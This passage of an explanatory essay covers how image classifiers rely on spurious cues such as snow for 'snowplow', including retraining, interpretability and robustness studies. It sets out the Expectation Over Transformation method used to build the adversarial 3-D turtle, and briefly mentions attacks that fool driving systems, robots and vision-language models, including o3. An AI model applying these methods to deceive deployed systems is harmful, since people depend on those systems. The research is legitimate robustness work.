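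Spectral decoupling also helped with photographs of celebrities, in which blond men were rare. It raised the share of blond men whose hair colour was correctly identified from 40.35% under ordinary training to 83.24%. Gradient starvation would predict these results, though a penalty on confidence might help for other reasons.

### Learned but underweighted

Retraining only the last layer can help show whether a network has separate features for snow and plows but weights them badly, or never separated the two. In the procedure Moayeri and colleagues describe, engineers keep the learned features fixed and fit a new final layer on pictures in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Adding adversarial poses to the training data also changes what predicts the label, but in that experiment the rest of the network could change too.

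If a retrained last layer does well on fixed features, those features must already have contained the information it needed. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) makes the strong form of this claim in its title. If that claim is right, networks often learn core features despite the training incentives described above, but give them too little weight. Core risk minimisation and SpuFix instead start from spurious features that researchers have located inside a trained network.

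Li, Evtimov and colleagues provide useful tests of the claim in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They noticed that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because carton factories had put the photographs online. The watermark is a clear example of a contingent association. When the team laid a similar watermark over every ImageNet test photograph, one ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

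They then retrained only the last layer of such a network, adding watermarks to training pictures at random. The drop shrank from 25.4 points to 5.8, so the network's fixed features already contained the information needed to recognise most of the affected objects. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered backgrounds helped much less. The drop caused by a background from the wrong class fell only from 5.2 points to 4.7. Perhaps the fixed features mix objects with their usual scenery more thoroughly than with watermarks, or perhaps the altered pictures were poor training data.

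A harder test used UrbanCars, a dataset that Li and colleagues built by pasting cars onto scenes. The task was to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars had a matching background and 95% had a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car. An ordinary network scored 97.6% on similar pictures but only 28.4% when neither the background nor the object matched the car. Retraining its last layer on groups labelled for both cues raised this to 44.5%. Group DRO, which trained the whole network with the same labels, reached 75.2%, so underweighting was only part of the problem here.

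### When one shortcut replaces another

Waterbirds contains one misleading cue, but most real scenes contain several. UrbanCars has two, and Li and colleagues used it to test what happens when engineers know about only one. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a network lost when a single cue was misleading.

| Training | Background misleading | Nearby object misleading |
|---|---|---|
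| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 |
| Group DRO, nearby object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 |

Suppressing either cue, the background or the nearby object, more than doubled the damage from the other. The average-loss argument suggests that when the background no longer helps, training pushes the network harder to learn the nearby object, because the object still predicts the label 95% of the time and confident answers based on the background no longer keep the loss low.

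After one pass through the data in ordinary training, the network's answers matched the background for 82.6% of the test pictures and the nearby object for 60.6%. After another pass, both figures were about 71%. Methods that try to identify shortcuts automatically from a network's early mistakes therefore detected one cue or the other, depending on the point in training they used, and increased the network's reliance on the other.

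With real photographs too, reducing a network's reliance on one feature can increase its reliance on another. Li and colleagues retrained a network's last layer on repainted pictures so that it would use texture less. Before the retraining, adding a watermark to photographs of cartons raised the network's accuracy on them by 30 points. Afterward, it raised accuracy by 36 points. The repainting had left the watermark visible, so the watermark still predicted the label "carton". Balancing snow across all the vehicles in ImageNet might likewise make a network rely more on something else that regularly appears with snowplows, such as a flashing amber light.

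## The 3-D printed turtle and baseball

Marcus mentioned the snowplow mistake together with a 3-D printed baseball that a classifier labelled "espresso". Researchers at MIT and a group called labsix made the baseball and a companion turtle, which the classifier labelled "rifle". Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) explain how they made them in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The classifier was again Inception-v3, but this time the team caused the mistakes deliberately. They picked a wrong label, computed a surface pattern that would produce it, and had the pattern printed in colour on the object.

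An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it while people still recognise it. By 2017 researchers could easily make such pictures on a computer, but nobody had yet made a solid object that kept its wrong label while a camera moved around it.

### Why altered images usually failed in print

An attacker who knows a network's weights can run gradient descent on the picture instead of on the weights. Let $x$ be the original picture, $x'$ the altered one and $y_t$ the wrong label that the attacker wants. The standard method looks for

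$$\arg\max_{x'} \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert < \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. A program works out how each pixel affects the probability of $y_t$ and nudges all the pixels in the helpful direction. Each nudge can be too small to see, but there are a great many of them.

This works only if each change is multiplied by the weight it was chosen for. In an invented example, a classifier with a single layer reads a picture of 270,000 numbers. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker changes each number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign. Each change then adds 0.0001 to the score, for a total of 27, which would overturn almost any lead. If the picture moves sideways by one pixel, each change is multiplied by a neighbouring weight instead. If the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated, about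 half the changes now lower the score, and the total is typically about 0.05. Real networks have many layers and neighbouring weights are often similar, so a shift usually weakens the effect less than this.

In its blog post *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), labsix describes an altered photograph of a tabby cat that Inception-v3 labelled "guacamole". When the group rotated the picture slightly, the network labelled it "tabby cat" again.

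Printing adds further disturbances, including inaccurate colours, uneven light and camera noise. According to Athalye and colleagues, earlier researchers had printed altered pictures that still fooled a classifier when a phone camera viewed the page almost straight on. Others found that such pictures often stopped working when the viewpoint changed, and some took this as a reason not to worry about adversarial examples outside the computer.

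### Optimising for the average view

Athalye and colleagues put the disturbances into the optimisation itself. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), looks for one alteration that works well on average over many random views. Let $T$ be the range of transformations the attacker expects, such as rotations and changes of light. If $t$ is one of them, the classifier receives $t(x')$ rather than $x'$, and the method looks for

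$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda \,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ means the average over transformations drawn at random from $T$. Because of the logarithm, a pattern that fails badly in some views gets a low average. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.9 in half the views and 0.001 in the other half. Its average log-probability is about −3.5. A pattern that gives 0.5 in every view averages about −0.69, so it scores higher.

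The second term penalizes visible change. It compares the two objects as they appear in each view, since that is how anyone would see them. LAB codes colours so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the pattern fainter.

For a solid object, $x$ is the texture, meaning the flat image that a renderer wraps around the surface. The shape never changes. Applying $t$ means rendering the object in some pose, at some distance, against some background. Once the pose is fixed, a simple renderer computes

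$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

Each row of $M$ gives the weight of each texture point in one pixel of the picture. If a pixel falls evenly across texture points 7 and 8, its row contains 0.5 for each and zeros elsewhere, so its value is $0.5x_7 + 0.5x_8$. A pixel that displays only the background has a row of zeros and takes its value from $b$.

This formula makes the gradient easy to compute. If $g$ is the gradient of the objective with respect to the picture's pixels, then $M^\top g$ is the gradient with respect to the points of the texture. Alcorn and colleagues couldn't use this shortcut when they searched for bad poses, because changing the pose changes $M$.

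At each step, the team averaged across 40 views, at least eight of them new. The simulated object could be rotated to any angle but stayed at nearly the same distance from the camera, in front of a plain background. For the printed objects, the team also simulated camera noise and brighter and dimmer light. They added errors in each colour channel because even a good commercial colour printer reproduced the texture quite inaccurately. A wider range of conditions generally required a larger change to the texture, and the method is not guaranteed to work outside that range.

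### How often the objects fooled the network

The team first tested the method on ten 3-D models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi. They chose 20 random target labels for each model, which gave 200 altered objects, and rendered each object in 100 random poses. They then printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving it up and down.

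| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 simulated objects, average | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle ("rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball ("espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception-v3 labelled unaltered prints of the turtle and baseball correctly every time, so the printing process didn't cause the errors. It labelled the unaltered simulated objects correctly in only 68.8% of the random poses, presumably because many of the poses were odd. But it gave them the target label in just 0.01% of views, so almost all of the 83.4% is due to the altered texture.

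That 68.8% is also far above the 3% that Alcorn and colleagues found for the same network on random poses. Part of the reason is probably that Athalye and colleagues used different objects and kept them at a nearly constant distance.

According to the blog post, the network labelled the turtle "rifle" from every viewpoint and the baseball "espresso" from every angle. The paper reports lower rates for both, especially the baseball, which the network labelled "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs. Two prints are also a small sample, and success rates varied a good deal among the simulated objects, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points. Still, 59% is remarkable for a label chosen at random from ImageNet's list.

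When the network didn't choose the target label, it usually didn't choose the correct one either. After "rifle", its most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". It often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". So the pattern seems to have pushed the network towards a group of related classes rather than just one label.

### Whether the prints support Marcus

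Snow could produce the label "snowplow" because snow and snowplows often appear in the same photographs. The same explanation would work for "rifle" only if the pictures of the turtle contained something that often appears with rifles, and they contain nothing obvious of that kind. Athalye and colleagues chose the labels "rifle" and "espresso" at random, and their method had worked about as well in simulation on hundreds of other pairings of object and label.

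labsix sometimes photographed the prints against backgrounds that favoured the right answer, with the turtle underwater and the baseball in a mitt. The group reports that the prints still fooled the network, though, as it remarks, nobody would ever see a rifle underwater. A network that relied mainly on the background should have done better on these pictures. The post shows only a few of them and gives no success rate, so we can't tell from them how much the background helped.

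The prints are therefore poor evidence that networks confuse what accompanies a category with what belongs to it. They do show that a surface pattern can outweigh shape, since the altered turtle had the same head, flippers and shell as the unaltered one, which the network always recognised. This fits the finding that ImageNet networks depend heavily on small local patterns, but it is weaker evidence for it, because EOT searched for the most misleading texture it could find and changed nothing else. An attacker can also fool the network by searching over poses, without changing the texture.

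Marcus's other diagnosis, that networks fail on inputs unlike their training examples, fits the printed objects better. ImageNet presumably contains no turtle with such a shell. But unfamiliarity alone would explain a scatter of wrong labels, not "rifle" in 82 photographs and mostly firearms or a holster in the rest. The pattern must have pushed the network toward "rifle" in particular. If the same pattern occurs in real photographs of rifles, the network relied on a sort of association after all, though one that people don't notice.

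### Faint patterns that predict the label

Two of the turtle's makers, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, took up this question with other colleagues at MIT. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that standard datasets contain patterns that people can't perceive but that do predict the label. A network trained for accuracy learns these patterns too, and an attacker then exploits them.

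Their definitions use a choice between two classes, with $y = 1$ for one and $y = -1$ for the other. A feature $f$ is any number computed from a picture, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly* useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from some permitted set $\Delta$:

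$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a feature for visible ears has an average $y \cdot f$ of 0.8, and the permitted changes can move it by at most 0.1. Its average stays at 0.7 or more, so the feature is robust. A faint pattern in the fur might average 0.3, but if the same changes can move it by 1, the attacker can lower the average to −0.7, so that the pattern points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust.

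To test whether such features exist, they built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. They altered each photograph, say of a dog, very slightly until an ordinary network labelled it "cat". Then they gave it that label in the training set, although any person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these altered photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with their correct labels.

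The new network learned a good deal about real cats, whereas it should have learned nothing useful about them if the alterations had only exploited accidents in the first network. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs in ten classes, and for a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
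| Altered, with new labels assigned at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels assigned by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the more demanding test because the fixed rule makes visible features predict the wrong label perfectly. For example, every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "deer". A network that learned from visible features would then call ordinary dogs cats and score close to 0%. The network scored 43.7%, where guessing gives 10%, so it had learned a lot from the faint alterations despite the conflicting visible features.

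The theory also offers an explanation for why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, frequently with the same wrong label. Networks trained on similar data may learn similar faint features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

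On this view, training does not favor ears over an imperceptible pattern that predicts the label equally well. Using either one lowers the average loss, as using snow or plows does. But the distinction between robust and non-robust features differs from Marcus's distinction between inherent properties and contingent associations. Snow is a robust feature, because no imperceptible change to an image can remove it from a road, but it is only contingently associated with snowplows. A faint grain in an animal's fur may be a non-robust feature even though it is part of the animal.

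### Replies and later tests

The online journal Distill published several replies to Ilyas and colleagues, with their answers. Gabriel Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* raised a possible flaw in the version with random labels. When the attack pushes a picture towards "cat", it may also slightly strengthen visible cat features. A network might learn from even this small trace, because the random labels are otherwise unrelated to anything visible. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that this can happen. They had designed the fixed rule partly to guard against it, because under that rule the visible features point firmly to the wrong label and a small trace can't reverse them.

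A second reply, Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), pointed out that the formal definition covers some uninteresting cases. For example, a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues agree that their definition permits this but argue that their experiment excludes it, because an attack on such a mixture would change only the useless part, and a network trained on the results would have learned nothing that helped with ordinary photographs.

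The most important reply came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that carry no useful features. He trained ten extra networks $f_i$ for the same task as the target network $f$, and looked for a small change that minimises

$$L(f, x', y_t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x', y)\big]$$

where $L$ is the loss. The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong label $y_t$, while the second keeps the others on the correct label $y$. These examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but produced the same wrong label in a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples.

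Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his examples. The new network labelled 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly and gave 75.9% the label that the rule had assigned to their class, as one would expect if it had learned only from the visible dogs and cats and not from the alterations. When he used ordinary adversarial examples instead, the network labelled 23.7% correctly and followed the rule for 40.4%. So that network had learned from both the visible features and the alterations, but more from the visible features.

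Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had never claimed every adversarial example relies on useful features. Their argument holds if many do, because removing accidental weaknesses would then not solve the problem. They also note that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer to other networks, and that networks trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images, as their theory predicts.

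The turtle could be either kind. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) offer the best clue in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They first repeated the mislabelled-pictures experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. They then applied random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes to ordinary adversarial examples and to ones made by Nakkiran's method. The ordinary examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label.

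EOT discards patterns that stop working when the picture tilts, so averaging over views should favour patterns built from useful features. The near misses also suggest this, because an accidental weakness for "rifle" would not be expected to produce "holster" as well. However, this inference comes from tiny pictures and mild rotations, and Athalye and colleagues report results only for Inception-v3. Testing their turtle on other networks would have helped to settle the question.

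Crawford and colleagues also found that stronger attacks more often affected other networks. They scored each example by how much it changed the answers of four similar networks, with 1 meaning as much as a real change of class. With changes of up to 3/255 of the full brightness range, 39.6% of successful examples scored below 0.1, so those examples mostly affected only the network they were made for. With changes of up to 8/255, only 0.2% scored that low.

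In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether these features are useful outside the usual training with labels. They built one set of pictures containing only non-robust features and another containing only robust ones. They trained networks on each set, both with labels and in three ways that need no labels: matching two altered copies of a photograph, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then used a simple classifier to name the pictures from what the networks had learned.

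Li, Wang and colleagues divided each score by the score for ordinary pictures under the same kind of training, and took the worst of the four results. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On a small version of ImageNet, they scored 0.672 and 0.134. Adversarial examples transferred easily between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between kinds of training. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

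These results are consistent with the original experiment, since the features still predicted labels well for networks trained on labels, as Inception-v3 was. But they make it less likely that the faint patterns capture something about cats or rifles that any good learner would pick up. Snow would probably pass this test more easily, because a network has to represent a white road to fill in missing patches of it.

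Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon take a middle position in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021). They argue that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless on their own but are linked to features people recognise. One such pattern might be a speck of texture from the edge of a gun barrel. If they are right, the turtle's shell may have carried scattered fragments of a rifle's appearance that no person would recognise as parts of a rifle.

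### Signal, noise or artefact

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) thinks that much of this debate rests on a false choice between noise and real properties. A pattern that predicts labels on new photographs isn't noise, but Buckner proposes that it may be an artefact of the way some process handles its input, rather than a real property of the things photographed.

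His simplest example is a lens flare, which reliably indicates where the light is coming from. But its rings and streaks depend as much on the lens as on the sun, and nobody standing in the scene would see them. He also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees used to give him a visual migraine. During his stay there, the migraine's jagged shimmer predicted perfectly that he was cycling through that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

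Buckner leaves open whether the faint features are artefacts. Some birds see differences in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people, and those differences are real and matter to the birds. A network might likewise detect something real that people miss. What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so in that film they are part of the picture.

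He suggests several ways to find out. Researchers could trace which design choices produce which features, as they did when they found the cause of a checkerboard pattern in computer-generated pictures. They could also look for the same feature with very different methods, because an artefact of one method is unlikely to appear in the others. The comparison of four kinds of training is in effect such a test, and its result favours the artefact explanation, at least for those datasets.

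Another of Buckner's tests is intervention. Taking a pill for the migraine doesn't change the forest. He doesn't discuss snowplows, but the same test separates the snow from the plow. Clearing the road doesn't change a snowplow, whereas removing the plow leaves a truck that can't push snow. A feature can therefore be real, as snow is, and still fail the test for belonging to the vehicle. But a network trained on labelled photographs never runs this test, because it never intervenes on anything.

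The riddle in Buckner's title comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked why green emeralds confirm that all emeralds are green when they also fit the claim that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green before a certain date or blue after it. Quine answered that people evolved to notice the similarities that were useful to their ancestors. Networks have no such ancestry, so there is little reason to expect them to learn the similarities that people notice in the same photographs.

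### A few pixels of an unaltered photograph

These experiments all add something to a picture, but Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) only removed pixels in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They masked the pixels that mattered least to a network's answer, step by step, until they had a small set that was enough to keep the network's confidence high.

On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 classified 94.8% of images correctly from only 5% of their pixels, about 51 per image, compared with 95.2% from whole images. Four people who looked at 100 of these reduced images named 19.2% of them correctly. For the networks, the remaining pixels were evidently strong signs of an image's class, though they mean almost nothing to a person.

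However, the specks are partly specific to each network. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, scored 25.8% on the remnants chosen for the first. New networks trained on remnants reached 95%, compared with 51% for networks trained on random pixels, and Carter and colleagues take this as proof that the specks contain genuine statistical patterns. But the higher score may partly reflect how they chose the pixels. They used a trained network's output for the predicted class, so the positions of the surviving pixels could themselves reveal the class.

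The results on ImageNet bear more directly on the snowplow, because the network was Inception-v3. On average, 9.1% of a photograph's pixels were enough to keep the network at least 90% confident. In a photograph of a giant panda, the sufficient pixels included bamboo. For a pizza they lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Across 1,000 photographs, such pixels clustered near the borders, where the object usually isn't.

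The network that mislabelled the bus also classified photographs confidently when everything was masked except what looks like scenery. Bamboo accompanies pandas much as snow accompanies snowplows. These results are better evidence for Marcus's diagnosis than the baseball he cited.

It still doesn't show that the network ignores the panda, because other sets of pixels in the same photograph, including ones on the animal, might also have been enough. The search method may also partly explain why the pixels cluster at the borders. For ImageNet the team used a faster procedure that removes many pixels at once, and on CIFAR-10 that procedure also favoured the edges, while the original did not. Both procedures found pixels that were sufficient, but neither shows which ones the network relied on when it had the whole picture.

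### Later objects and newer models

Researchers have kept making objects like the turtle, though mostly to disrupt machines that drive or handle things. *SABER* (2025) reviews this work, from the first printed objects to textures that cover whole vehicles and hide them from detectors. It also introduces an object that disrupts a driving system's detection of *other* vehicles without touching them. This is a little closer to Marcus's concern, because the cause of the error is outside the misdetected vehicle. But the object was built to disrupt detection, and no training photograph would have linked it with cars.

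Robots guided by cameras have similar weaknesses. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes 3-D objects that disrupt a robot's control program while its camera moves. The attack also worked with other object shapes and camera positions, on models whose inner workings the attackers couldn't inspect, and with real objects as well as simulated ones. *Tex3D* (2026) alters the surface textures of 3-D objects to attack models that combine vision, language and action.

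An attacker can probably make a robot or a driving system fail more easily than make it produce a particular wrong name. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found this difference in models that take a 3-D shape as input and describe it in words. Small changes to the shape readily produced a wrong description, but getting a model to give a specific wrong description was much harder.

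Attackers can still alter a flat picture so that a model gives it a label they chose. *V-Attack* (2025) includes an altered photograph of a dog that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 called a cat after thinking for 12 seconds. The photograph stayed in digital form, so the alteration didn't have to work after printing or from different angles.

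## Looking inside a classifier for the feature that decided the label

Researchers use several methods to find out why a network gave a photograph a particular label. Some mark the parts of the picture that affected the label. Others search the network's final features for scenery that the network learned to associate with a class, and a few then remove the suspected feature to see whether the label changes.

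### Heatmaps of a single picture

One of the best-known demonstrations happens to involve snow. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME, a method for explaining one answer from any classifier. LIME divides a picture into patches, makes many copies with random patches hidden, and records the classifier's probability for the label each time. It then fits a simple sum to those probabilities:

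$$g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if patch $j$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and the patches with the largest $\beta_j$ are the explanation.

Suppose a picture has only two patches, an animal and the snow around it. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90 for the whole picture, 0.20 with the snow hidden, 0.80 with the animal hidden and 0.15 with both hidden. If LIME counts all four versions equally, it gives the snow a weight of 0.675 and the animal 0.075, so it would highlight the snow.

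To test whether such explanations help people, Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. They then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Two answers were wrong: a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students judged the classifier first without explanations and then with them.

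| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The same students answered both times, so some may have changed their minds only because they had longer to think. But the change is large, and highlighting the snow probably caused most of it. Since the researchers built the fault in, we can't learn from this study how often ordinary training produces similar faults.

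In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a fault they found that nobody had planted. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people watching him. The team's classifier, an older kind that was not a deep network, recognised horses in a standard photograph collection partly by a photographer's source tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the team removed the tag from one of these pictures, the classifier no longer labelled it "horse". When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the label changed from "car" to "horse".

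Their heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score for a label and shares it out backwards through the classifier. In its simplest form, a unit $i$ with activation $a_i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j$$

so each unit gets credit in proportion to what it contributed to the next layer. At the end, every pixel has a share. Nobody can look through thousands of heatmaps with much care, so the team also wrote a program that groups similar ones. For the horse pictures, it separated heatmaps centred on a horse and rider from ones centred on the tag or on hurdles and other riding equipment.

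A heatmap alone is weaker evidence than the edit with the car, because it shows which part of the picture mattered but not always what in that part mattered. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the highlighted region covered both a cougar and some wires. They altered the picture to strengthen the feature, which showed that the feature responded to the wires. A heatmap of the overturned bus could be similarly ambiguous if it highlighted the lower half of the picture, where snow, road and vehicle meet.

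### Cues that nobody suspects

The students in the husky study only had to recognise the snow that LIME highlighted. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help when the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted artificial signals in training pictures and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then applied three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, methods that measure a model's response to a named concept, and methods that rank training pictures by their influence on an answer.

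None of the three methods was reliable when the user did not know the signal in advance. They did especially badly with signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes highlighted a planted signal in models that did not rely on it, so a user who already suspected that signal could have wrongly concluded that the model relied on it.

Snow is an easier case because it is visible and Marcus had already named it. But someone who expects snow may accept any heatmap with some red on the road as evidence. If the network had responded to flat winter light instead, a heatmap would probably not have shown that.

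Casper, Li and colleagues note in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown faults. They attribute this partly to the tools' dependence on a particular dataset, because a tool that examines only existing pictures can't reveal how a network responds to something absent from them. A search through ImageNet could reveal a link between snow and snowplows, but would be less likely to reveal what happens to the evidence for a bus when the bus is on its side.

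### Five features for every class

One way to find unsuspected cues is to begin with the network's own features and ask people what each one responds to. For Salient ImageNet, a dataset of marked core and spurious features, Singla and Feizi started with the 2,048 features just before the final layer of a ResNet-50. They ranked the features for each class $i$ by

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{ij}$$

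where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the average strength of feature $j$ in training pictures that the network labels $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is its weight for that label. If a feature averages 2.0 and has a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the logit on average. They kept the top five.

The ResNet-50 was adversarially robust. Individual features in such networks tend to correspond to things people can recognise, and strengthening one visibly changes the picture. In an ordinary network, strengthening a feature mostly produces noise.

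Five crowd workers then judged each feature by looking at the five pictures that activated it most, along with heatmaps and exaggerated versions of the pictures. For the class "pretzel", all five voted that Salient ImageNet's *Feature 1154* was part of the main object, with confidence ratings from 3 to 5 out of 5. One wrote that the focus was on the pretzel's structure.

The first version covered 232 classes. Singla and colleagues extended it to all 1,000, for a total of 5,000 class-feature pairs. By majority vote, 4,370 pairs were core and 630 were spurious. The spurious pairs came from 357 classes, and in 15 of those classes all five features were spurious.

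So an entry for "snowplow" should exist, but a search did not find it, and whether any of its five features is snow has not been checked here. The nearest published example is "snowmobile", which has a spurious feature in the background, presumably snow. Singla and colleagues took the 65 snowmobile pictures in which this feature was strongest and added noise to the regions that activated it. A standard ResNet-50 that had labelled all 65 original pictures correctly got 14 wrong with the noise.

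Even if the snowplow entry listed no spurious feature, snow could still have affected the bus's label, because the entry covers only five of 2,048 features, and those came from a different network. The entry would be more informative if it listed snow, because that would show that at least one network trained on ImageNet uses snow as evidence for "snowplow".

### How much networks rely on the rest of the picture

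Once the regions are marked, researchers can add noise to them and compare how much accuracy falls. In one extreme case, Singla and Feizi found that noise on any spurious feature of the class "drake" (a male duck) lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, while noise on any core feature lowered it by less than 5. Across four networks, they found no significant difference between the accuracy lost from noise on core features and on spurious ones, and concluded that none of the networks significantly distinguished the two.

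That conclusion sounds close to Marcus's, but it depended on comparing different sets of pictures. Singla and colleagues later compared the core region with everything outside it, using the same pictures for both measurements. They also corrected for how well each network tolerated noise in general. On this measure, all 42 networks were more sensitive to the core region. The average score was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, where 0 means equal sensitivity and 1 is the maximum.

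Networks with nearly equal accuracy on unaltered photographs could also differ considerably when noise covered everything outside the core region. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-v4 were within 0.4 points of each other on the unaltered photographs but 9.2 points apart with the noise.

A smaller analysis in the same paper uses no noise and is closer to the snowplow mistake. Singla and colleagues took pictures that the robust ResNet-50 had wrongly assigned to a class and measured that class's core and spurious features in them. They then compared these measurements with those from pictures that did belong to the class. In a picture of a fireboat that the network labelled "airship", the core features of "airship" were weak and a spurious one, apparently cloudy sky, was strong.

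They ran this comparison for 324 classes. In 84 of them, wrongly labelled pictures had stronger spurious features and weaker core features than correctly labelled ones, as Marcus's account would predict for "snowplow". In 17 classes the pattern was the reverse, and in the other 223 neither pattern appeared. Errors that clearly fit Marcus's description are therefore common but far from universal.

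### Training against the scenery

The same markings can guide training. Singla and colleagues call their method core risk minimisation. It adds random noise everywhere except the core region and asks the network to give the right label anyway:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x + z \odot (1-c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

The mask $c$ is 1 on core pixels and 0 elsewhere, so the noise $z$ doesn't change the core. If nobody has marked a picture, the mask is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to ordinary training. The team left out the noise for about half the batches, because otherwise the networks became worse on clean pictures. They also added a second penalty to make the loss less sensitive to small changes outside the core.

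| ResNet-50 training | Unaltered pictures | Noise outside the core | Noise on the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| Noise and penalty combined | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

The network was trained on noise much like the test's, so some of the gain in the third column may come from tolerance of that noise. But general tolerance of noise would not explain why accuracy fell when the noise covered the core. The results support the view that ordinary training leaves core features underused, but they don't show how well the network would classify an object in an unusual place.

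Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, avoided artificial noise by sorting photographs that already exist. They measured how strongly a picture shows the spurious features of its class:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

$S(c)$ is the set of spurious features for class $c$. For each feature, the formula subtracts the class average from the feature's strength in the picture and divides by the standard deviation. A picture of an otter in the water scores higher than one of an otter on land. The *spurious gap* of a class is the accuracy on its highest-ranked pictures minus the accuracy on its lowest-ranked ones.

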